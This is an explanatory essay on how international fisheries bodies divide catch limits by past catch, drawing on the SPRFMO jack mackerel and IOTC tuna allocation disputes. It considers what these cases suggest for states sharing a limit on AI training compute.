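# Dividing Fishing Quotas by Past Catch, and What It Suggests for Sharing a Limit on AI Training Compute

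## How countries set and share limits on fishing

If states agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI models, they might also have to agree on how much each could use. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the number of chips, their speed and the time they run. States would have to divide a limit on their combined training compute, which they have never tried to do, but a uniform limit on each training run would leave nothing to divide.

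Many commercial fish stocks cross borders or live partly in waters that belong to no country, so several countries fish the same stock, and a limit on the total catch means little until they agree on how to divide it. Cox (2009), in *Quota Allocation in International Fisheries*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that treaty bodies generally divide the fish according to past catches, but face growing pressure to include more countries, especially developing coastal ones. A limit on AI training compute could well cause a similar dispute, since a few states use most of the compute now and the others may not want a treaty to preserve that lead. In both cases, no world authority could force a state to comply. Fisheries are not the only precedent, and Cox also looks to water and greenhouse gases for lessons. Because chips do not reproduce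 as fish do, parts of the comparison will fail.

### Waters, fleets and scientific advice

A country's fishing rights depend first on where the fish are. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, which governs most uses of the ocean, gives a coastal state sovereignty over a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles (Irish Statute Book, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea 1982*). Beyond that, the state may have an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extending up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from the shore.

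In the EEZ, the coastal state has "sovereign rights", which are narrower than sovereignty. Haas, Goodman and colleagues note in *Fact of fiction*, a paper on the vocabulary of quota talks, that negotiators sometimes misuse these terms. Sovereign rights exist for a particular purpose, here the use and conservation of natural resources, and come with duties towards other states. They still give the coastal state strong control over fishing, because foreign vessels need its permission to fish in its EEZ. Vessels usually get permission through an access agreement, under which they pay fees and follow the coastal state's rules.

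The high seas are the waters outside all these zones. Under the Convention's high-seas articles (United Nations, 2017), every state, including landlocked ones, may fish there, and no state may claim any part of them as its own.

Negotiators sort countries by their relation to the stock. In quota talks, a coastal state is one whose EEZ contains the fish. A flag state registers fishing vessels and is responsible for what they do. A distant-water state sends its vessels far from home, to the high seas or to other countries' EEZs. One country can be several of these. For example, a country on the Indian Ocean with its own tuna fleet is both a coastal state and a flag state. For stocks that cross EEZ boundaries, states set rules together in fisheries commissions, officially called regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs).

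How much fish countries can safely catch depends partly on biology. A very small stock adds few fish in a year because it has few breeders. A stock at its natural maximum adds almost none because food and space have run short. Yearly growth is largest at a size in between, and fleets that catch only that growth leave the stock the same size. That catch is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that a stock can support indefinitely. In the simplest textbook model, a stock of *B* tonnes grows by *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*) a year, where *K* is the size of the stock without fishing and *r* is its growth rate when it is small. Growth peaks when *B* is half of *K*, so the MSY is *rK*/4. If *K* is one million tonnes and *r* is 0.4, the MSY is 100,000 tonnes a year.

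Real assessments are more elaborate and much less certain, because scientists can't count the fish and have to infer the size of the stock from catch records and surveys. They then advise the commission, but the states make the decision.

### The total, the shares and the membership

A regime for a shared fish stock has to settle the total catch, each party's share of it, and who may be a party. When states set the total in tonnes per year, it is called the total allowable catch (TAC). Scientists can say a lot about the total but much less about the shares, because the amount a stock can yield doesn't depend on who catches it. Membership matters because a newcomer's share must come from existing members' shares or from a higher total. Cox quotes a 2007 study of good practice by Lodge and colleagues, which called the division of fishing rights "subjective and highly politicized" and warned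 that its success or failure can affect almost everything else a commission decides.

An invented example shows how a state can accept the total and still refuse its share. Two states fish one stock. State A, with an old and large fleet, catches 90,000 tonnes a year, and state B, which is still building its fleet, catches 30,000. Scientists estimate the maximum sustainable yield at 100,000 tonnes a year, so the current total of 120,000 is too high. If the two states do nothing, the stock will shrink until it yields only 80,000 tonnes a year. A will then catch 50,000, while B will still catch 30,000 because of its new boats.

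Both states should want the limit of 100,000 tonnes, since it gives them 20,000 tonnes a year more to share than they would have without it. If they divide it by past catch, A gets 75,000 tonnes and B gets 25,000, because A caught three tonnes for every one of B's. That leaves B worse off than it would be with no agreement, so B can sincerely accept the science and the limit but reject the deal.

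Cox takes from game theory the general rule that states will reach an agreement only if none of them does worse under it than it would alone. A state therefore needs *sT* to be at least *d*, where *T* is the total, *s* is the state's share and *d* is the catch it expects without a deal. In the example, any share for B between 30 and 50 per cent meets this condition for both sides. The condition does not determine which share within that wide range they should choose, so the two can go on arguing about fairness long after they have agreed that a deal would benefit both. Cox treats fairness as a practical matter too, since a single state that thinks its share unfair may find it best to defect and break the agreement.

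The example also shows why countries may be tempted to settle a dispute over shares by raising the total. If A insists on 75,000 tonnes and B on 35,000, they can agree to a limit of 110,000. Both get an acceptable share, but the stock is overfished. The total and the shares are formally separate decisions, but in a negotiation each can influence the other. Cox lists how to separate them among the issues that governments should take up.

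(Tonnes are of course a crude measure of what a state wants. Governments also care about jobs, profits, licence fees and having a fleet at all, and a payment from A might persuade B to take fewer fish.)

An agreement needs more than acceptable shares to hold. Cox points out that without monitoring, each party has reason to cheat before the others do. Having more parties makes an agreement harder, because there are more conflicting aims to reconcile and there is more to police.

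### What the law of the sea settles

Under Article 61 of the Convention (Irish Statute Book text), a coastal state sets the allowable catch within its own EEZ. It must use the best scientific evidence available to it to keep stocks at levels that can produce the MSY, or to restore them to those levels. This standard leaves states some discretion, because the article does not define the MSY and states may adjust the target for environmental and economic factors, including the needs of fishing communities and the special requirements of developing states.

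Article 62 requires a coastal state to determine its own capacity to harvest and, if this is less than the allowable catch, to give other states access to the surplus. A state with an allowable catch of 40,000 tonnes and boats that can catch 25,000 would have 15,000 to offer. Because the state determines both figures, it has a lot of influence over whether there is any surplus. When it chooses which states to admit, it must consider its own economy and national interests, the claims of landlocked and other disadvantaged neighbours, the requirements of developing states in the region, and the need to limit economic disruption in countries whose people "have habitually fished in the zone". The Convention therefore recognises past fishing, but this article does not specify how much it should count relative to the other considerations.

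When a stock lives in the EEZs of two or more countries, Article 63 requires them to "seek" to agree on the measures needed to conserve it, but does not require them to reach agreement. The same duty applies to a coastal state and the states that fish the adjacent high seas when a stock lies across the edge of the EEZ (a "straddling" stock). For tuna and other highly migratory species, Article 64 adds a duty to cooperate throughout the region, inside and outside the EEZs, and to set up an organization for that purpose where none exists.

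Freedom to fish on the high seas also has conditions. Article 116 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes it subject to a state's other treaties and to the rights and interests of coastal states. Articles 117 and 118 require states to control their own nationals as far as conservation requires, negotiate with other countries that fish the same resources, and create commissions where appropriate. Article 119 applies the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) standard to the high seas, with the same qualifications, and forbids measures that discriminate "in form or in fact" against the fishermen of any state. Countries with small and large past catches can each read that last rule in their own favour. None of these articles gives a formula for dividing the catch.

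By the early 1990s these duties were clearly not enough. *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement* (Swan, 2024), a guide for governments, describes collapsed stocks such as cod in the northwest Atlantic, weak enforcement, and frequent disagreements over allocation. The high seas' share of the world's marine catch had also grown, from an estimated 5 per cent in the 1970s to over 10 per cent in the 1980s. After six sessions of talks, a UN conference adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement by consensus in August 1995. The agreement covers straddling and highly migratory stocks and came into force in December 2001.

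The Agreement (United Nations, 1995) sets much firmer rules for the total catch than for how states share it. States must base measures on the best science available (Article 5) and may not postpone them because the science is lacking (Article 6). Rules for the high seas and for EEZs must be compatible, so that the stock is protected across its whole range (Article 7). Under Article 10, states must agree, "as appropriate", on rights such as allocations of the allowable catch. Article 11 lists considerations for the rights of new members, and Article 24 covers the special requirements of developing states, but the Agreement does not rank these considerations. Haas and colleagues conclude that international law contains very little guidance on which interests should count in an allocation or how to balance them.

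The Agreement covers membership in more detail. Under Article 8, only states that join the relevant commission, or agree to apply its rules, may have access to the fish those rules cover. The commission may not exclude a state with a "real interest" in the fishery. The Agreement does not define "real interest", and Cox reports that states still dispute whether a state needs a record of fishing in the area or whether a general concern for conservation is enough.

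A commission also has limited authority over coastal states' own waters. The duty of compatibility leaves these states' sovereign rights intact, so Haas and colleagues read the Agreement as allowing a coastal state to set a catch limit for its own EEZ independently of the commission's allocation, though it must still cooperate. Distant-water states don't have this option because they have no EEZ in the region.

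### Consensus, votes and objections

Members of a fisheries commission may decide by consensus, meaning that a measure passes without a vote if no member objects. A single member can then block a measure, which leaves the old rule in place, or no rule if there was none. Voting prevents this, but few governments will let a majority of other countries set their catch, so treaties that provide for voting may also let members opt out of a measure.

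In the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, for example, each member has one vote, whatever the size of its fleet, under the 1993 founding treaty (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement for the Establishment of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission*, 2019). Two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a binding conservation measure, while a simple majority can adopt a non-binding recommendation. The secretary then notifies the members of a binding measure, which takes effect 120 days after the date in the notice unless the commission chooses another date. Any member that files an objection within those 120 days is not bound by the measure, and it does not have to give a reason.

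Suppose the notice gives the date as 1 January in a non-leap year. Members can object until 1 May. The remaining members then have another 60 days, until 30 June, to object as well. This second window makes sense for quotas because a state may have accepted a cut on the understanding that its rivals would take one too, and it can reconsider if a rival opts out. If more than a third of all members object (at least 11 in a commission of 30), the measure no longer binds the others either, though they may still apply it. Members can withdraw their objections at any time.

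An objection under these rules is lawful. It frees a state from the specific number it objected to, but the state remains a member and keeps its general duties under the Law of the Sea Convention, including the duty to cooperate on conservation. When a member dislikes its share, a commission that works by consensus tends to set no new limit, while one that votes can set a limit that does not bind the member that disliked it most.

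Under the same treaty, members decide by consensus how to share the commission's costs. The treaty lists what they should consider, including an equal basic fee and a variable fee based on factors such as each member's catch and income per head. Its article on conservation measures has no such list for dividing the fish.

If states A and B from the example belonged to a larger commission of this kind, the other members could vote through the 100,000-tonne limit, with 25,000 tonnes for B. B could object within 120 days and keep building boats. A would then have 60 days to decide whether to object too or keep to its 75,000 tonnes while B fished outside the limit.

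## How past catches are turned into national shares

A fisheries commission that wants to divide a total allowable catch usually starts from the parties' records of what they caught before. It picks a reference period, meaning the years whose catches will count, and gives each party the same fraction of the TAC as it had of the catch in those years:

quota of a party = (*c* / *W*) × *T*

Here *c* is the party's catch in the reference period, *W* is all parties' combined catch in that period, and *T* is the TAC. The party's share is *c*/*W*. Economists use the term "grandfathering" for dividing a new limit in proportion to past use.

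Calculating the shares is easy once everyone agrees on the numbers. They often disagree, because each choice of years, waters and records gives some countries a larger share and others a smaller one.

### Choosing the years

In this invented example, three countries fish one stock for four years. A has an old fleet in decline, B catches the same amount every year, and C has a new fleet that is growing fast.

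| Catch in tonnes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Nobody disputes these catches, but they support very different shares:

| Reference period | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 63.2% | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Years 3 and 4 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| All four years | 52.5% | 30.0% | 17.5% |
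| Each country's best two years | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

With a TAC of 100 tonnes, C's quota is about 5 tonnes if the first two years count and about 29 if the last two do. A will argue for the early years and C for the late ones. B has little at stake in that choice, but it should oppose letting each country choose its own best years, because that would help countries whose catches vary, and B's are steady.

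Best years are riskier still when states set their limits directly from them, without dividing by *W*. If A, B and C each promised to stay within its best single year, they could together catch 130 tonnes, more than they ever caught in one year. Countries in the South Pacific agreed to limits of this kind in 2009, when they promised to hold their jack mackerel catches to the levels they had recorded in 2007, 2008 or 2009.

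A commission can also combine average catches from two periods. *Present and future allocation approaches for internationally shared fish stocks*, by Bailey, Ishimura and colleagues, describes a formula used in the northwest Atlantic in the early 1970s. The commission divided 40 per cent of each TAC by average catches over ten years and another 40 per cent by average catches over three years. It gave 10 per cent to coastal states and kept 10 per cent for special needs. If the invented countries used all four years as their long period and the last two as their short one, the two catch-based parts would give A 38.1 per cent of the TAC, B 23.4 and C 18.4. The remaining 20 per cent would depend on which countries counted as coastal or as having special needs.

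Reference periods have no standard length. In the eastern Pacific, the tuna commission used catches from 1985 to 1998 as one of four criteria for its purse seiners (boats that surround a school with a net), and catches from 2000 to 2002 for its longliners. Bailey and colleagues say it is unclear why the ten years in the Atlantic formula were considered the long term.

### Which waters and whose records

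The South Pacific jack mackerel fishery is one example of the formula in use. Catches peaked at about five million tonnes in 1995, and by the end of 2010 scientists put the stock at 11 per cent of its unfished size. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) held its first meeting in early 2013 and needed a limit quickly. Under its *Conservation and Management Measure for Trachurus murphyi* (the fish's scientific name), members were to share 360,000 tonnes that year in proportion to their reported catches for 2010.

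SPRFMO's *Data Submitted to the Secretariat* (2013) lists the catches used to calculate the shares. For 2010, Chile reported 464,808 tonnes, China 63,606 and Belize 2,240. The quotas imply that the commission counted about 704,400 tonnes in all. Chile's share was therefore 66 per cent, for a quota of 237,551 tonnes, and China's was 9 per cent, for a quota of 32,507 tonnes.

Using a different year would have changed these figures, for some countries by a lot. Belize caught 15,245 tonnes in 2008, which would have made its claim relative to Chile's catch about three and a half times as large as it was on the 2010 figures.

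The choice of waters had an even bigger effect. Chile took more than three quarters of its 2010 catch inside its own EEZ, and those fish counted because it had agreed to let the commission's limit apply there. On high-seas catches alone, Chile's share would have been about 31 per cent. (Catches by foreign vessels inside an EEZ raise a further dispute, over whether they belong to the history of the flag state or the coastal state.)

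It was also unclear whether the reported catches could be believed. Russia's catch history caused the most trouble. It had reported 41,315 tonnes for 2010, but according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013), it had authorised only one ship for the fishery that June, the *Lafayette*. French officials had inspected the ship in Papeete in January and found no fishing gear on board. They later described it as a former oil tanker that processed fish. Peru had reported 40,516 tonnes for the same year, and its data showed that four Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the *Lafayette*. If both reports were accepted, the same fish could count towards two countries' shares.

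Russia insisted that the ship was certified for fishing and that its catch report was correct. At the hearing, its representative said that a Russian vessel with a large quota may hire other vessels to help fill it, and their catch then counts against the first vessel's quota. The secretariat, which never received the detailed fishing records it had asked for, left the figure out of its data, and the commission gave Russia no quota.

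Russia objected and calculated its own share. Adding its 41,315 tonnes to everyone else's catch gave it about 5.5 per cent of the total, and it announced that share of the 360,000 tonnes, which is 19,944 tonnes, as its own limit. If the commission had accepted the report, every other party would have lost 5.5 per cent of its quota, which for Chile meant about 13,000 tonnes. But the other parties had already divided the whole 360,000 tonnes among themselves, so Russia's claim raised the sum of the limits to 379,944 tonnes.

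Missing records, by contrast, reduce a country's share. Suppose C's boats land their fish on beaches where nobody weighs them, and its government has figures for only half of what they caught. If shares are based on catches from the last two years, C's share drops from 28.6 to 16.7 per cent. Shares would not change if every country missed the same proportion of its catch, but countries with many small boats and few inspectors are likely to miss more than others. Bailey and colleagues report that Seychelles raised this problem in the Indian Ocean in 2012 and proposed using social and economic factors for countries with poor catch records.

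### Fishing for history

If a country knows or guesses that this year's catch will count, a fish is worth more to it than the market price. An extra tonne raises both the country's own catch *c* and the total *W*. The share therefore rises by

(1 − *s*) / *W*

where *s* is the share before the extra tonne. (This is the derivative of *c*/*W* with respect to *c*, so it holds for small changes.) For C in years 3 and 4, *s* is 0.286 and *W* is 210, and one more tonne adds 0.0034 to its share. With a TAC of 100 tonnes, C gains about 0.34 tonnes of quota every year for as long as the key, the agreed set of percentages, stays in force. A loses 0.20 tonnes a year and B loses 0.14.

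After three years C has more than recovered the tonne. If C's government discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a permanent gain of 0.34 tonnes a year is worth 0.34/0.05, or 6.8 tonnes, today. The government could let its boats fish at a loss, or pay them to, and still gain overall. A has a weaker incentive to do the same, since its share is already large and an extra tonne would gain it only 0.27 tonnes a year. If all three catch 10 per cent more, their shares stay the same and the stock is smaller.

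C also has a reason to prolong the talks. If the parties always count the two most recent years, an agreement at the end of year 2 gives C 5 per cent, while an agreement two years later gives it 29 per cent. Bailey and colleagues say one fault of using catch history is that members have an incentive to block a deal until they have built up their fleets and catches.

The evidence that countries behave this way is suggestive, though thin. Cox, drawing on a 2007 study by Lodge and colleagues, writes that potential members have put off talks about joining a commission until their fleets match the share they hope for. This is based on what officials and researchers have observed, with no estimate of how much extra fish anyone caught. A firmer example comes from the eastern Pacific, where the tuna commission limited the capacity of fleets and found that some were manipulating the capacity of their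 vessels. The *Lafayette* affair also fits the incentive, but the case record does not establish why Russia reported what it did.

A country has an incentive to overstate its catch before the shares are fixed and to understate it once it has a quota. Bailey and colleagues describe underreporting in the Atlantic tuna fisheries, where members already had quotas, as "pathological".

A longer reference period helps a little. If all four years count, C's extra tonne earns 0.21 tonnes a year. Another remedy is to use a period that has already ended, since no country can add to its catch in those years. SPRFMO did something like this in 2013 when it declared that catches from 2011 onwards would not count in future decisions on shares, at least until it reviewed the measure. In 2011 the parties had agreed on a voluntary cut to 60 per cent of their 2010 catches, but four delegations said they could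 not accept it and China said it would meet it only in part. Excluding catches from 2011 onwards therefore also protected countries that had held back from losing share to those that had not.

### Keys that outlast the catches

The 2013 division of jack mackerel was supposed to be temporary. The commission's chairperson told the review panel that it was a one-year "distribution of limits" and no allocation at all, and the measure itself ruled out its use as a precedent. It also moved a tenth of every other party's quota to Chile, "on a one-off basis". Thirteen years later the shares look like this:

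| Party | Share by 2010 catches | Share of 2013 limit, after transfer | Share of 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 66.0% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| European Union | 9.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| China | 9.0% | 8.1% | 6.5% |
| Vanuatu | 6.5% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Peru | 5.8% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| Russia | none | none | 3.5% |
| All others | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.3% |

The figures for 2026 follow from SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for Trachurus murphyi* (2026). They are not fully comparable with the earlier ones, because the limit has also covered Ecuador's waters since 2020. The commission now uses a fixed key for 2024 to 2033. It gives Chile 66 per cent of the catch scientists advise for the stock's whole range, China 5.97, the European Union 5.96 and Russia 3.24. All the shares in the key add up to 91.4 per cent, which leaves the rest for waters outside the measure, in practice Peru's. The stock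 has recovered strongly, and the limit for the regulated area has grown to 1,531,071 tonnes. Because the key consists of percentages, members don't have to renegotiate shares each time the limit changes.

A party can keep its share in such a key long after it stops fishing. SPRFMO's *Memorandum to assist the 2023 Review Panel* (2023) lists quotas, transfers and catches for each party. Vanuatu transferred its whole quota in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and caught nothing, yet the new key still gives it 4.3 per cent, or 72,098 tonnes in 2026. Chile, by contrast, received large transfers and caught 444,321 tonnes in 2019, above its initial limit of 381,572 tonnes.

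That led to a new argument over which catches should count as history. The commission adopted the new key in February 2023 by 13 votes to 3. The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) record that Russia and China objected to their shares, though China later withdrew its objection. Russia complained that the new percentages relied on catches made with borrowed quota, although the rules described all transfers as "without prejudice" to later allocations. The European Union replied in its memorandum to the panel that the commission had stayed within its wide discretion.

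If members can gain catch history by fishing other members' quota, every loan of quota is a risk for the lender. The effect here was small, though. Chile took about 78 per cent of the catch from 2017 to 2019, and applying the formula again to those years would have given it that share. Instead, its share rose from 64.6 per cent in 2019 to 66 per cent in the new key. Once a key exists, negotiators seem to adjust the old percentages rather than run the formula again, so catch history matters most before the first division.

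The European Union has a much older set of keys for dividing quotas among its own members. Ministers set them in 1983, based mainly on average catches from 1973 to 1978, with adjustments for regions that depended heavily on fishing and for catches that fleets had lost when other countries extended their zones to 200 miles. Under this system, which the Union calls "relative stability", each member gets a fixed percentage of the Union's quota for each stock, so its tonnage rises and falls with the TAC. Catches from the 1970s have therefore affected quotas for more than four decades, including those of fishers who were not yet born then.

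Some keys have no recorded basis. Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed on shares of southern bluefin tuna in 1986, and the commission they later founded adopted those shares. Bailey and colleagues report that no record exists of how the three countries chose them.

### The Atlantic tuna criteria

Commissions have tried to base shares on more than past catch. The best-known attempt is a list of criteria that the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted in 2001 after long consultations. Cox reproduces it in full. To qualify for a quota, a country must be a member or a cooperating non-member and be able to apply the commission's rules and supply accurate data. The list then gives 15 criteria for the size of the quota. Historical catch is only one of these, and others include the state of the stock and where it lives, the needs of small-scale fishers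 and coastal communities, dependence on the fishery, food security, and each country's record of compliance and research.

ICCAT never agreed on how much each of these criteria should count, and without weights they can't be combined into a single share. If *f* is a country's share under one criterion and *w* is the weight of that criterion, the country's overall share is the sum of *w* × *f* over all criteria, provided the weights add up to one. Suppose C has 17.5 per cent of the catch over four years and half of all the people who depend on the stock for a living. If catch has a weight of 0.8 and dependence 0.2, C gets 24 per cent. If the two count equally, it gets about 34 per cent. The choice of weights thus matters as much as the choice of years did, and each delegation can calculate in advance which weights suit it.

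Cox describes a proposal by Caddy (1996) in which the parties would propose criteria, an independent panel would measure how each country scored on them, and the parties would then negotiate only how much weight to give each criterion. This would take the factual disputes out of the bargaining, but the parties' interests would still conflict.

The quotas of 2002 show how ICCAT used its unweighted list. It gave Mexico 25 tonnes of western bluefin tuna in recognition of the country's "aspirations". Its recovery plan for northern swordfish included quotas for the traditional fishing countries and nine others, among them Morocco, Barbados and China. It also offered shares of eastern bluefin to Libya and Morocco, which had stayed out of earlier agreements because they disliked their quotas. In most of these cases, the justification was the country's existing fishing or its wish to fish more. The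 members clearly accepted arguments other than catch history, but they used them mainly to make marginal additions to the quotas. For eastern bluefin, the total was well above what ICCAT's scientists had advised.

ICCAT reissued its criteria in 2015. Haas and colleagues, who discuss tuna commissions more generally, find that the weight of each criterion is still unsettled and that members bargain over shares instead of applying a formula. In 2023, the 41 members of ICCAT's panel on tropical tunas were still trying to agree on a total catch and how to divide it.

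### Why negotiators keep returning to past catch

Cox argues that when a list of allocation factors has no explicit, measurable criteria, historical catch will inevitably be the default, whatever else is on the list. The simplest reason is that catch figures already exist. Catch reports are flawed, but they are easier to compare than needs or aspirations, and they give delegates a starting point that none of them made up for the negotiation.

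Governments also have to defend the result at home. Boats, loans and jobs depend on the national catch, so a minister who gives up a third of it for the sake of a better principle will face opposition from those who stand to lose them. Cox describes these talks as taking place both between countries and between users within each country, and thinks this is why past use carries so much weight in water and climate negotiations too. Domestic pressure also helps explain why hardly anyone proposes auctioning quotas, since states are unlikely to agree to pay for fish they have been catching for free. But public subsidies paid for some of the investment in boats that catch history protects, and Haas and colleagues point out that it then rewards the subsidy a second time.

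Perhaps the most practical argument for basing shares on current catches is that the states with the largest fleets will sign. Under this rule, every party takes the same percentage cut. In the earlier example of two states and a limit of 100,000 tonnes, both would have to cut their catch by a sixth, and state A, with the larger fleet, would still catch much more than without a deal. An equal split would give A only the 50,000 tonnes it expected to catch anyway, so it would gain nothing by signing. An agreement without A would leave three quarters of the current catch unregulated, so it makes sense to start with a rule that A can accept.

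This supports grandfathering as a way to get a first agreement, but it is little evidence of whether the agreement will work. Bailey and colleagues conclude that schemes built on catch history or on the abundance of fish have so far failed to make fishing sustainable. In the northwest Atlantic, where shares had followed past catches since the early 1970s, members lodged an average of ten objections a year in the 1980s and 1990s, and objectors often set their own quotas. The rule also does much less for a country whose fleet is still growing, such as state B in the same example, which would catch more with no agreement.

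## Why developing coastal states reject catch history as the basis

Most of the 29 members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) are coastal states. Many are developing countries that had few or no large tuna boats while fleets from Europe and East Asia built up their catch histories. A formula based on past catch would preserve those fleets' lead.

The coastal states argue that tuna caught by foreign vessels in their EEZs should count as their catch, and that they should not lose out because they were once too poor to build fleets. They also cite Article 24 of the Fish Stocks Agreement, which concerns the burden that conservation places on developing states. Distant-water members answer that their ships and contracts produced the catch. A committee of the commission has worked on the dispute since 2011 and still has no formula.

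### Fifteen years of talks

The Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria has met since 2011, according to the International Pole and Line Foundation (IPNLF), which promotes catching tuna one at a time. IOTC's *Report of the 7th Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria* (2021) covers a session in March 2021, so the committee had met only six times in its first ten years. It met ten times in the next five. After the commission's annual session in 2017, the foundation told the trade news site IntraFish that members had for the first time held "meaningful discussions" on dividing the fish.

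Coastal states have tried to improve their position by acting together. FCWC, a fisheries body for the Gulf of Guinea, reported that at the June 2019 annual session in Hyderabad, South Africa and 15 other members called for a joint proposal on dividing fishing rights. Their number matches the name of the coastal states' bloc, the G16. With today's membership, 16 votes could block any formula. If every member voted, 16 would be four short of the two-thirds majority needed to pass one, and distant-water members could still object to a formula that passed.

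The bloc's members disagree on some points. In May 2026, for example, South Africa proposed one set of yellowfin limits while Tanzania, Kenya and Mauritius proposed another, which they later withdrew.

In October 2023, the committee asked the commission's secretariat for a tool to simulate the effects of different formulas. IOTC's *13th Meeting of the Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria (TCAC)* shows that the secretariat had built one by the Bangkok session a year later. In Bangkok, members agreed on three broad criteria and decided to start with the five main species (yellowfin, bigeye, skipjack, albacore and swordfish). They hoped the commission would adopt a formula in 2027.

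At the next in-person session, in Zanzibar in July 2025, members produced two rival rules for foreign catches in EEZs. Perraudeau, writing for IPNLF, reported that the European Union, Japan and Korea had for many years wanted shares based on their long activity in the region, and still did. She thought the following meeting could be "make-or-break". That meeting took place in Perth in February 2026, and IOTC's *Report of the 16th Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria* (2026) sets out the design members discussed there.

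### Three pots of quota

The committee's independent chair, Quentin Hanich, proposed dividing each TAC into three parts. He based the percentages on consultations with members, who have not agreed to them. For an invented TAC of 400,000 tonnes, they would work out like this:

| Part of the TAC | Suggested share | Tonnes | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5–10% | 20,000–40,000 | Every current member, equally |
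| Special requirements | 10–25% | 40,000–100,000 | Developing states |
| "Fishing interest" | 65–85% | 260,000–340,000 | Members with catch history, or with tuna in their waters |

The baseline would give each of the 29 members only about 690 to 1,380 tonnes, regardless of how many large ships it had. Hanich found little interest in increasing the baseline.

The second pot most directly addresses the claims of poorer countries. The committee has drafted three ways of dividing it, all of which give 40 per cent in equal parts to small island developing states and the least developed countries. In the example, each would get between 1,600 and 4,000 tonnes if ten members qualified. The drafts differ mainly in how they treat other developing countries, which could receive equal shares or shares based on national income. A further 20 per cent would go to countries that meet at least two of seven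 indicators, such as high fish consumption per head or many jobs in fish processing.

A country with no boats could transfer this quota to another member, so the quota would have some value even before the country built a fleet. The country would lose the quota as it grew richer, because the commission would periodically review which countries still qualified.

Members generally accepted this process but none of the three options. One member wanted the indicators measured in absolute numbers instead of per head, which would help countries with large populations. Another wanted priority for the smallest and poorest countries. The drafts are rough, and the percentages in one add up to only 80.

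Hanich advised against making the second pot larger than the suggested range, because every extra tonne would have to come from the third pot, which could also serve developing states' ambitions. Whether it does depends on how members divide it. If they use only the catches of each flag state, at least 65 per cent of the TAC will follow the old rule. If they credit coastal states for catches in their EEZs, or for the tuna that live there, the third pot could be worth far more to many coastal states than the second.

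Members couldn't even agree on a name for it. Supporters of "fishing interest" said that catch history looks only at the past, while the new term also leaves room for the plans of coastal states. Others insisted on "catch history" and said it fairly represented how the fisheries had developed. (The parts are also a package. Hanich reminded delegates that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a state can accept the second pot in principle and withhold its consent until it has seen the third.)

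### Tuna caught in another country's waters

Suppose a Spanish ship pays for a licence and catches tuna in Kenya's EEZ. Coastal states argue that these fish belong in Kenya's catch history, because Kenya had sovereign rights over them. Countries treat other resources this way. Oil that a foreign company pumps in Kenya, for example, counts as Kenyan output.

Distant-water members said in Perth that such catches resulted from their own fishing capacity and the access agreements they had paid for. Some also pointed out that tuna migrate. A fish caught in one EEZ in March might have been on the high seas in January, so they saw little reason to credit the country whose waters it was crossing when it was caught.

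The argument from contracts is stronger than the argument from migration, but it is insufficient. A licence fee pays for the right to fish for a certain time, and selling a licence doesn't by itself show that the coastal state gave up a claim to future quota. Migration weakens any state's claim to a particular fish, including the flag state's. And if location didn't matter, fleets would have had no reason to pay for access to EEZs.

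There is also a practical argument for moving slowly, because ships, canneries and ports all depend on the present arrangement. Both of the Zanzibar drafts therefore shifted catch history in stages. The first moved all of it to the coastal state in the end. The second started with the flag state and moved only a percentage. In Perth, members merged them into one rule with three unknowns:

- In the first year, the coastal state receives *X* per cent of the catch history that foreign vessels built up in its waters.
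- Over the next *Z* years, its part rises in steps to *Y* per cent and then stays there.
- The flag state keeps the rest.

If the steps are equal, the coastal state's percentage after *k* years of the transition is

*X* + *k*(*Y* − *X*)/*Z*

Take an invented case in which a foreign fleet has a history of 100 tonnes a year from one coastal state's EEZ. With *X* at 20, *Y* at 80 and *Z* at 6, the coastal state starts with 20 tonnes and gains 10 more each year. By year 7 it has 80 tonnes and the flag state has 20. The table compares this version with a faster and a slower one:

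| Version | *X* | *Y* | *Z* | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 10 | Year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 20 | 80 | 6 | 20 t | 50 t | 80 t | 80 t | 80 t |
| Fast | 50 | 100 | 5 | 50 t | 80 t | 100 t | 100 t | 100 t |
| Slow | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0 t | 6 t | 12 t | 18 t | 30 t |

Over the first ten years, the coastal state would receive credit for 590 of 1,000 tonnes in the middle version, 850 in the fast one and 90 in the slow one. All three fit the agreed text, because members decided only that *X* and *Y* must lie between 0 and 100 and that *Z* must not allow an endless transition. Agreeing on one text is some progress, but it has not settled the conflict, because each side can still insert the numbers it wanted all along.

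These tonnes are catch history, which members would still have to convert into quota. Suppose the members' histories total 1,000 tonnes, the TAC is 800 tonnes, and the third pot is 75 per cent of the TAC, or 600 tonnes. If members divide that pot by history alone, each tonne of history becomes 0.6 tonnes of quota. In the middle version, the coastal state's quota from these fish rises from 12 to 48 tonnes, and the flag state's falls from 48 to 12.

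The dispute is largely about who collects the money. A coastal state without enough boats could sell its quota to the ships that already catch the fish, so the same ships might go on catching them. But the state would then have quota to sell as well as access, which should strengthen its bargaining position.

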